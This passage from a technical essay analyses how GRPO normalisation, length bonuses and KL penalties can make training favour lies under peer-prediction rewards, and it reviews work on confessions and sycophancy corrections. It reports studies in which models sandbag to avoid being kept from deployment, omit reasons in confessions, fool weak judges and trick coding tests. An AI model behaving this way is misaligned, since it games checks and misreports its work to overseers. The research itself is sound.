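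About half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. Of 3,188 forecasts, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without it. In the second row the counts were 10 and 13, so nearly the whole gap reflects worse probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs, the model trained without the division was still significantly better under both rewards. The division mostly harmed calibration, making the models too confident.

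### When the division is harmless

Overconfidence is not the only possible result. For events with several outcomes, Ye and colleagues proved that in a large group the division replaces the honest probability of each outcome with one proportional to

probability / (standard deviation of the score if that outcome occurs + ε).

If the honest probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% and the corresponding standard deviations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training pushes the reported probabilities towards about 32%, 29% and 39%, so the least likely outcome gets the highest probability. The target matches the honest probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal. The proof assumes that every response in the group has the same evidence. Each response in the experiments ran its own searches, so the theorem describes only part of what happened in them.

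The matching payment in the two-agent example meets the condition if the program scores the whole group against one peer report. Some responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, and the standard deviation is the same whichever answer the peer gives. The truthful report still earns the higher reward 52% of the time.

Many peer-prediction payments reward a match on a rare answer more than a match on a common one, and the division can undo this weighting. Suppose a match on "bad" earns 3 and a match on "good" earns 1. A reviewer who had a bad experience expects a 40% chance that the peer also reports "bad". Honesty earns 1.2 on average, and lying earns 0.6. After the division, both kinds of match count equally, so the payment in effect rewards simple agreement. Lying then earns more, because it matches the peer's report 60% of the time and honesty matches it 40% of the time.

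### Peers in the same group

A developer could save computation by using the other responses in the group as the peers. Each response then affects the rewards of the others, so subtracting the mean is no longer harmless. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a response gains by lowering the others' rewards, because GRPO compares each response with the group's mean.

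In a group of two responses, a matching payment has no effect, because both responses always receive the same payment and neither gains an advantage from it. In a group of K responses, a symmetric payment like this keeps only (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the weight it would have if the peers were fixed. A margin of 0.04 counts as 0.027 in a group of four and 0.034 in a group of eight, before any division. Terms that depend on one response alone, such as a length bonus, keep their full weight.

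Gao and colleagues were mainly interested in rewards for varied answers, and they tested their predictions on a 9-billion-parameter model. It chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a bonus equal to the share of the group that had chosen differently. The highest average reward for the group requires choosing the best option 54% of the time. With two responses per group, GRPO without the division chose it every time. With larger groups, the policies settled almost exactly where the theory predicted:

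| Group size | Without the division: predicted | Trained | With the division: predicted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 79.7% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Here the division brought the policy closer to 54%. Its effect follows no simple pattern, and in a group of six it would hardly change the result.

In a second experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward favoured matching the real distribution of answers there. Before training, the squared error was 0.197. GRPO with two responses per question and no division by the standard deviation raised it to 0.491, because the model nearly always gave the majority answer. With the division, the error was 0.508, so subtracting the mean caused most of the increase.

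Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's total reward, and lowered the error to 0.081. With a matching payment, this counts every match twice, once for each response in the pair. Gao and colleagues also give a version that treats the other responses as fixed and counts each match once, which is closer to the assumptions behind the equilibrium results for peer prediction.

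### Groups in which every payment is equal

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small added terms. Suppose four responses all match the peer and earn 1, and a length bonus of 0.001 per token makes their rewards 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003. The mean is 1.0015 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In a group where two responses match and two do not, the advantages without a bonus are 1 and −1. A three-token difference in length therefore changes the advantage more (by 2.68) than matching the peer does (by 2).

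This can reverse the preference for truth if a group with equal payments contains both truthful and false reports. Suppose the program scores each response in the two-agent example against a different peer, and a group contains one truthful report and one lie that is a single token longer. The truthful report alone matches its peer 28% of the time, and the lie alone 24%. In the remaining 48%, both match or both fail, and the lie scores higher because it is longer. The lie therefore scores higher 72% of the time. Without the division, the lie would have to be more than 40 tokens longer for training to favour it.

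Scoring both responses against the same peer removes these ties when there are only two possible reports, but ties can still occur with three. If the peer reports C, a truthful A and a false B both score zero, so their lengths determine which gets the higher reward.

Ties also become more common as a policy improves. With groups of eight responses, a model that is right 95% of the time gets every answer right in about 66% of groups, and in those groups only the added terms separate the responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a related problem in groups where nearly all responses are correct. A correct response that is longer than average can get a negative advantage, so training discourages it. Subtracting the mean is enough to cause this, but in a tied group, dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect much larger.

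*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that noise in the reward has the same effect as a small bonus, because the division magnifies any small difference to about 1. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a learned preference model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

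The evidence from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) is more mixed. A list of recommendations could earn credit in proportion to how many of 40 people had named one of its items. If only one list in a group earned anything, normalisation gave it the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward and no length control broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model trained normally with length control, and the division helped. The paper therefore treats the magnification of small rewards as a worst case.

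### Multiplying the rewards by a constant

Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't protect a small margin. In the tied group, the rewards become 100.0, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.3. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation both become 100 times larger, so the advantages still range from −1.34 to 1.34. Multiplying only the mechanism's payment doesn't help in this group either, because the payments remain equal.

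The constant ε is the only part of the formula that does not grow with the rewards. It has almost no effect at the tiny values that programs normally use. If ε were 0.01, the largest advantage in the tied group would fall from 1.34 to about 0.13, but multiplying the rewards by 100 would then undo most of that reduction.

### Dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They were concerned that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. They also removed the division by response length. That division makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. According to the overview *Reinforcement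 Learning* (2024), the advantage in Dr. GRPO is the same as in RLOO except for a constant factor.

The case for this change is strong for truthful reporting, because it restores the honest forecast as the target and keeps a 0.001 difference in length reward at 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts has nearly the same benefit, since any one group has little effect on that standard deviation.

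On mathematics with an answer key, the change has much less effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested versions of GRPO on school-level problems with a model of about a billion parameters. The version without either division scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain is smaller than the difference between its two runs.

Dr. GRPO does not remove every distortion either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When rewards are 1 or 0, the model learns only from these groups. On hard questions, their mean reward overstates how well the model usually does, so a correct answer gets too small an advantage. With eight responses and a 10% chance of success, the average in these groups is about 18%. The paper proves that dividing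 by the standard deviation does not correct this. The bias is less serious for truthful reporting, because the average update over all groups, including tied ones, still points in the right direction.

Dropping the division has a drawback, because it also magnifies small margins that favour the truth. Suppose the program scores a large group against one peer, and half of the responses are truthful. The standard deviation of the matching payment is 0.5, so the division raises the margin from 0.04 to 0.08. For the log payment, the standard deviation is only 0.04, so the margin rises from 0.0032 to 0.08. Standard GRPO applies the KL penalty after this step. For a reference policy that lies 80% of the time, the KL coefficient above which lies remain more common than truthful responses is therefore about 0.067 with either payment. Without the division, it would be 0.033 for the matching payment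 and 0.0027 for the log payment.

A developer who drops the division can recover most of this by multiplying the payment by a constant, which the division would otherwise cancel. The log payment must be multiplied by 12.5 to reach a margin of 0.04.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address a different problem with GRPO. Suppose two responses can each earn 1 point for correctness and 1 point for format. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the second difference is twice as large. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results and rescales them across the batch, so the advantages in the second case are twice those in the first.

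In five runs on using software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO without the division learned to make correct tool calls as well as it did with GDPO, but it did not reliably learn the required format. GDPO did better than standard GRPO on both correctness and format. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO while keeping more responses short.

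These results support using GDPO when every reward is reliable and the developer wants the model to satisfy all of them. But when the truthfulness margin is small, GDPO can make a reversal more likely. In the earlier example, a group contains one truthful report and one lie that is a token longer, both scored against the same peer. After separate normalisation, the truth has an average advantage of 0.04 from the payment, while the lie always has an advantage of 1 from its length. With equal weights, the lie is far ahead on average, even if the original bonus was only 0.001 per token. In standard GRPO, the payment would have determined which report came out ahead, and the truth would have won 52% of the time.

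GDPO lets the developer weight the normalised rewards, and here the weight on length would have to be less than 4% of the weight on the payment. Keeping the original bonus small no longer helps. Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model concentrates on the easy one, so the weights often fail to set priorities. Length is easier to learn than a payment that favours the truth only 52% of the time. GDPO does not solve the forecasting problem either, because it still divides the proper score by its standard deviation within each group. With two responses, the 90% forecast still beats the honest 60%.

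## Ways to keep the truthful report preferred

A developer can prevent some reversals without altering the mechanism by subtracting a bonus at the end of the response after granting it earlier, or by dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Neither change is enough if the developer wants the added term to affect the finished response, or if the reference policy usually lies. The developer then has to enlarge the truthfulness margin, change how the rewards combine, or reward the report separately from everything else.

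### Payments designed for a chosen margin

Jurca and Faltings first choose the margin Λ, then use a linear program to set the payments. The program minimises the average payment to an honest reviewer while ensuring that honesty earns at least Λ more than lying after both good and bad experiences, and that no payment is negative.

With one peer, the solution pays only for matching reviews. Let g₁ be the chance that the peer reports "good" when the reviewer had a good experience, and g₀ the same chance when the reviewer had a bad one. The payments are

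matching "bad" reviews: Λ × (g₁ + g₀)/(g₁ − g₀)

matching "good" reviews: Λ × (2 − g₁ − g₀)/(g₁ − g₀).

For Alice's plumber, g₁ is 0.87 and g₀ is 0.39, so a margin of $1 requires the payments of $2.62 and $1.54 given earlier. An honest review then costs about $1.41 on average. In the two-agent example, the chances are 0.52 and 0.48, and both payments are 25Λ. Paying 1 for a match is therefore already the cheapest way to get a margin of 0.04, and a margin of 1 would require a payment of 25.

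Adding peers lowers the cost of the margin. With three peers, the cheapest scheme pays a reviewer only if all three agree with the review, and the average cost of an honest review of the plumber falls to about $1.15. A developer training a model doesn't pay in money, so a better goal is the largest margin for rewards of a given size, and requiring unanimity is a poor way to get it. In the two-agent example, a reward of 1 for agreeing with three unanimous peers gives a margin of only 0.030. Giving that reward for matching the majority of the three raises the margin to 0.059, and with nine peers it is 0.093. It can never exceed 0.2, because the agent's own signal is right only 60% of the time. These figures assume that the peers make independent errors.

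Paying for unanimity also makes it profitable for all reviewers to give the same answer, whatever they saw. Jurca and Faltings prevent this by paying mainly when all but one of the other reviewers agree with the report, which requires at least four reviewers. A small extra payment for contradicting a unanimous group stops "always say good" from being an equilibrium. In the plumber example, making honesty the only equilibrium in which all four reviewers follow the same rule raises the average cost to about $1.82. It costs less to allow dishonest equilibria but make sure they pay reviewers less than honesty does.

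### Payments based on inaccurate estimates

These calculations require the designer to know how well one agent's signal predicts another's. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if that estimate is wrong. In its example, two agents label pictures as cats or tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1 to an agent. The cheapest scheme pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement, so an honest agent earns exactly 0.1 on average.

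If the agents are actually right only 80% of the time, honest labelling earns 0.056, and guessing without looking becomes the better choice. With a reward of 1 for agreement and a penalty of 1 for disagreement, honest labelling is worth the effort at any shared accuracy of about 66% or higher. In language-model training, a length penalty on reasoning similarly discourages effort, so a reward that only just offsets the penalty may teach the model to guess.

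Their general method adds a safety margin δ to these requirements and keeps the largest payment, κ, as small as possible. The guarantee survives if the agents' true beliefs about one another differ from the designer's estimate by at most

δ/(2κ),

where the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event.

Multiplying a payment does not protect the preference for truth against such errors. In the two-agent example, the truthful report earns more only if the chance of a match is above 50%, so it loses its advantage if the designer's estimate of 52% is 2 or more percentage points too high. With a payment of 25, the truthful report's margin is 1 if the estimate is right, but −1 if the true chance is 48%.

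Han and colleagues also designed a mechanism that learns the agents' beliefs over time. It starts by paying agents for matching known correct labels, then uses their reports to improve its estimates and reduce the safety margin. Over T rounds, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the overpayment per round shrinks. The proof assumes that the agents' accuracies stay fixed, but a policy's accuracy usually changes during training. The mechanism also needs correct labels to start from, which some tasks don't have.

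### Multiplying the payment

A larger payment does help against a KL penalty or a length bonus. If the developer multiplies the payment by s, the objective becomes

s × payment − β × KL = s × [payment − (β/s) × KL].

Multiplying the payment by s has the same effect as dividing β by s, because factoring s out of the objective does not change which policy is best. The odds of the truthful report over the lie become the reference odds times exp(s × margin/β).

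Lowering β and multiplying the payment have different effects once the objective includes another reward, such as a length bonus. Lowering β strengthens the bonus as well as the payment, so the policy lies more if the lie has the higher total reward. Multiplying only the payment strengthens it relative to both the penalty and the bonus.

Suppose the reference policy lies 80% of the time and β is 0.05. The table gives the values of the multiplier s at which the best policy tells the truth 50% and 99% of the time. The last two rows add a length bonus of 0.001 per token and assume the false response is 50 tokens longer.

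| Other terms | Truthful share | Matching payment, margin 0.04 | Log payment, margin 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 50% | 1.7 | 22 |
| KL penalty | 99% | 7.5 | 93 |
| KL penalty and length bonus | 50% | 3.0 | 37 |
| KL penalty and length bonus | 99% | 8.7 | 109 |

These multipliers have no effect if the training algorithm divides the payments by their standard deviation before adding the other terms.

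A larger matching reward also makes training noisier. Multiplying it by 7.5 raises its standard deviation from 0.5 to 3.75. The margin grows by the same factor, so it is no easier to detect. If the learning rate stays the same, each random match or mismatch moves the policy 7.5 times as far. Lowering the learning rate to compensate gives up the faster learning from the larger reward.

With the KL penalty alone, the best policy's divergence from the reference also rises, from 0.07 at s = 1 to 1.54 at s = 7.5. The larger divergence is necessary if the reference policy lies, but it removes some of the protection an honest one provides. *Avoiding AI Deception*, which covers experiments on training models against a lie detector, attributes part of the models' honesty to the KL penalty.

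The loss of protection matters most on prompts where the mechanism itself rewards the lie more than the truth. In the example with a quality score of 0.11, the margin was −0.04. If the reference policy is honest 80% of the time on such a prompt, the best policy is honest 64% of the time at s = 1 but only 1% of the time at s = 7.5.

Stronger optimisation can shift a policy towards lying even when truthful responses have the higher average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the average of exp(reward/β) for each kind of response, which gives great weight to rare high rewards. Suppose every truthful response earns 0.52, while 99% of the reference policy's lies earn 0.475 and the other 1% are worded in a way that earns 0.975, so lies average 0.48. At β = 0.5, training slightly raises the odds of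 truth. At β = 0.05, or at β = 0.5 with the rewards multiplied by 10, training multiplies the odds of lying rather than telling the truth by about 90. This can happen if a judge model also rewards particular wordings, but not if the reward depends only on the report.

### Bonuses only for reports that pass a check

A developer can give the bonus only to reports that pass a check, instead of making the reward for truthful reporting larger than the bonus. If the check uses an answer key, no wrong answer can score higher than a correct one, however large the bonus is.

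Requiring a match with a peer's report is a much weaker check, as it was when the length penalty applied only to matching reports. If only the lie is long enough to earn the bonus, lying earns more reward than telling the truth once the bonus exceeds 0.083, about double the threshold of 0.04 without the check.

A model could judge the reports instead, but it may mistake honest reports for dishonest ones. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether language models could use a verified record to decide if a reporter was honest. Three large models reliably identified dishonest reporters but sometimes misjudged honest ones. Their verdicts on honest reporters varied with irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". The test used only 64 simulated cases.

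Penalties based on imperfect checks have the same problem. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on coding tasks. In one set of runs, a penalty based on self-reports took 2.0 reward units from honest attempts, although the number of honest solutions did not clearly fall. If the judge's errors depend on wording, training can also reward the policy for using wording that passes.

The check must also not reveal the peers' reports while the agent can still change its own. Jurca and Faltings proved that no payment can make honesty strictly better after every signal if the agent already knows what the others reported. Once those reports are known, the payment for each answer doesn't depend on the agent's own signal, so an answer that pays the most after one signal also pays the most after any other.

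In the two-agent example, suppose a program marks the model's answer as not qualifying for the bonus and lets the model try again. This reveals that the peer gave the opposite answer, so the model can earn the full payment by switching. An honest first report would fail to match the peer's 48% of the time, so the model would have an incentive to abandon its own signal on nearly half of all questions.

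### Constraints and strict priorities

A developer can also maximise the added terms while keeping the average payment above a set level. In the two-agent example, a fully honest policy averages 0.520. If the developer requires 0.518, the policy can still lie 5% of the time. Under the log payment, the same allowed loss of 0.002 would let the policy lie 62% of the time, because each lie reduces the expected payment by only 0.0032.

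Checking such a condition takes a lot of data, since it takes about 250,000 samples of the matching payment to put a difference of 0.002 two standard errors from zero. If the condition covers the average over many prompts, the policy can also concentrate its false reports on the prompts with the smallest margins, where they reduce the payment least.

In training, a program usually enforces a constraint by putting a weight on the payment and raising that weight when the average payment falls too low. With the 50-token length difference, the lie gains 0.05 and loses 0.04 times the weight, so the two reports have equal totals when the weight is 1.25. The program can find this weight even if the margin isn't known in advance, but it relies on the same noisy estimates of the average payment.

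Lexicographic ordering ranks responses by payment first and uses the bonus only to break ties, so no bonus can make up for a lower payment. When the ranking uses expected payments, the truthful report comes first wherever the margin is positive, but the bonus determines the order where the margin is zero.

It can reverse the preference when applied to the payments in a single training group, because the bonus decides every tie. In the earlier example, where a truthful report and a slightly longer lie are scored against different peers, the lie would again win 72% of the comparisons.

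Scoring each report against many peers before comparing them makes ties rarer. Ordering the rewards correctly is still not enough in an algorithm such as GRPO, because the size of the gap between rewards affects the update, as *HACKTRACE* also points out.

### Confessions

The developer can avoid the comparison between payment and bonus by giving the report its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this approach for reports about the model's own behaviour. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, and admitting a fault does not reduce it.

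OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all responses, so the share of misbehaving responses that went unconfessed must be higher. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

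In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why honesty might earn more reward even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward. If the model then denies having tricked them, the denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, so an honest admission may convince the judge more often.

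The truthfulness margin here is the probability that an admission convinces the judge minus the probability that a denial does. If these are 90% and 50%, the margin is 0.4, ten times that of the two-agent example. If admitting the trick also lost the model the answer's reward of 1, lying would earn 0.6 more than admitting it. Separating the confession's reward from the answer's reward therefore matters even when the margin is large.

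OpenAI tested the idea with a weak judge that scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to add false word counts that fooled the judge. The judge became worse at detecting wrong answers during training, but the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that confessions can become more honest while answers become less honest, though admitted faults are easy to check in a word-counting task.

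In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to say, when it had misbehaved, that it had therefore failed to meet an objective, and changed its confessions little otherwise. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model deliberately answered questions wrongly because a high score would have prevented its deployment. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was the most important part.

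It is hard to tell how much of the overall improvement came from greater honesty. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion or ambiguous instructions, and training may instead have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly. To measure honesty itself, researchers would need a setting where the model knows about a fault but usually denies it before training.

### Shared parameters and separate reports

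Separate rewards for the answer and the confession can still change the same parameters. Suppose the answer reward favours deception by 0.5 and the confession reward favours honesty by 0.4. If one internal parameter controlled honesty in both outputs, and they were equally sensitive to it, training would push it toward deception with a net strength of 0.1. If each output also has its own parameters, both can reach the behaviour their own reward favours, but changes to the shared parameter can still affect one output while the other is learning.

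*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids part of this problem by putting the honest reporter in a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the program switches off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the main answer. But the adapter runs on top of the main model, so later training of that model can still change the reporter's output.

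Other evidence suggests that a separate honest persona may not be worth the extra effort. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied five settings in which versions of Anthropic's Claude models lied, either because they had been fine-tuned to lie or because of the prompt. Training the models to answer honestly on unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised their average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training separate honest personas worked less well than these simpler methods.

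Asking for a separate report without training it may add very little. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested GPT-5.6-sol on 100 logs in which a database query had never returned, each followed by a question that only that query could answer. In one condition, the model had to add a structured record after its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. The missing data was mentioned in both the answer and the record in 30 cases, and in neither in the other 70.

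Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" instead cut the number of answers that left out the problem from 73 to 9, although most of the others still used the old data and only added a caveat. Rocchia's experiment shows that a model given a separate place to report problems may still not report one that it leaves out of its answer. The experiment doesn't show why the records matched the answers, and the model wasn't trained on a separate honesty reward.

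A model trained to confess may also be honest only where it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models with opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model from late in reinforcement learning was much more sensitive to these beliefs than an earlier version. When the later model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises only 9% of the time. A request for a confession clearly signals that honesty is being graded, so honest confessions are weak evidence that the model reports truthfully elsewhere.

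In the two-agent example, the equivalent change is to train the words that state the report on the matching payment alone, and apply the length bonus only to the explanation. The bonus then can't directly favour the lie, but it still trains the policy to write longer explanations. Because the report and the explanation depend on the same parameters, this could make the policy more likely to choose reports that are easy to elaborate. Confessions also come after the answer, so they can reveal a false answer but don't prevent it.

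### The smallest correction for a known bias

A developer that knows the reward favours a particular kind of falsehood can subtract just enough reward to cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues worked this out for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. They start from the best policy under the ordinary reward and a KL penalty, then find the policy with the smallest KL divergence from it among those that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does.

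The result is the same as training with a penalty λ on every response that agrees with the false belief. For each prompt,

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among the others. Without the correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by exp(−λ/β), so this value of λ returns them exactly to where they started. It leaves the relative probabilities of different agreeing responses unchanged, and likewise those of the other responses, so the policy keeps whatever else it learned from the reward.

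The same formula applies to lying in the two-agent example. With the 50-token length difference, the lie's total reward is 0.01 higher than the truth's, so the penalty is 0.01. In the example with rare high-reward lies, the penalty is about 0.22 at β = 0.05, even though lies earn less on average, and it falls to zero at β = 0.5. A developer who changes β or multiplies the reward therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

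The correction prevents training from making lies more common, but it does not make the truthful report more likely than the lie. If the reference policy lies 80% of the time and the reward favours the lie, the corrected policy also lies 80% of the time. If the uncorrected policy already lies less than the reference, the penalty is zero. A developer who wants a policy more honest than the reference would need a larger penalty.

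Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can then become more common on some prompts if it becomes less common on others.

The bias was common in their experiments. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

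Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among sampled responses. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that the smallest penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

The correction depends on detecting agreement reliably. A response can support a false belief through what it emphasises or omits, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. For truthful reports in general, the detector would have to recognise lies, which developers usually cannot do when they turn to peer prediction. A known side effect, such as extra length, is easier to measure, but the developer would still have to train the corrected policy and measure what it reports.
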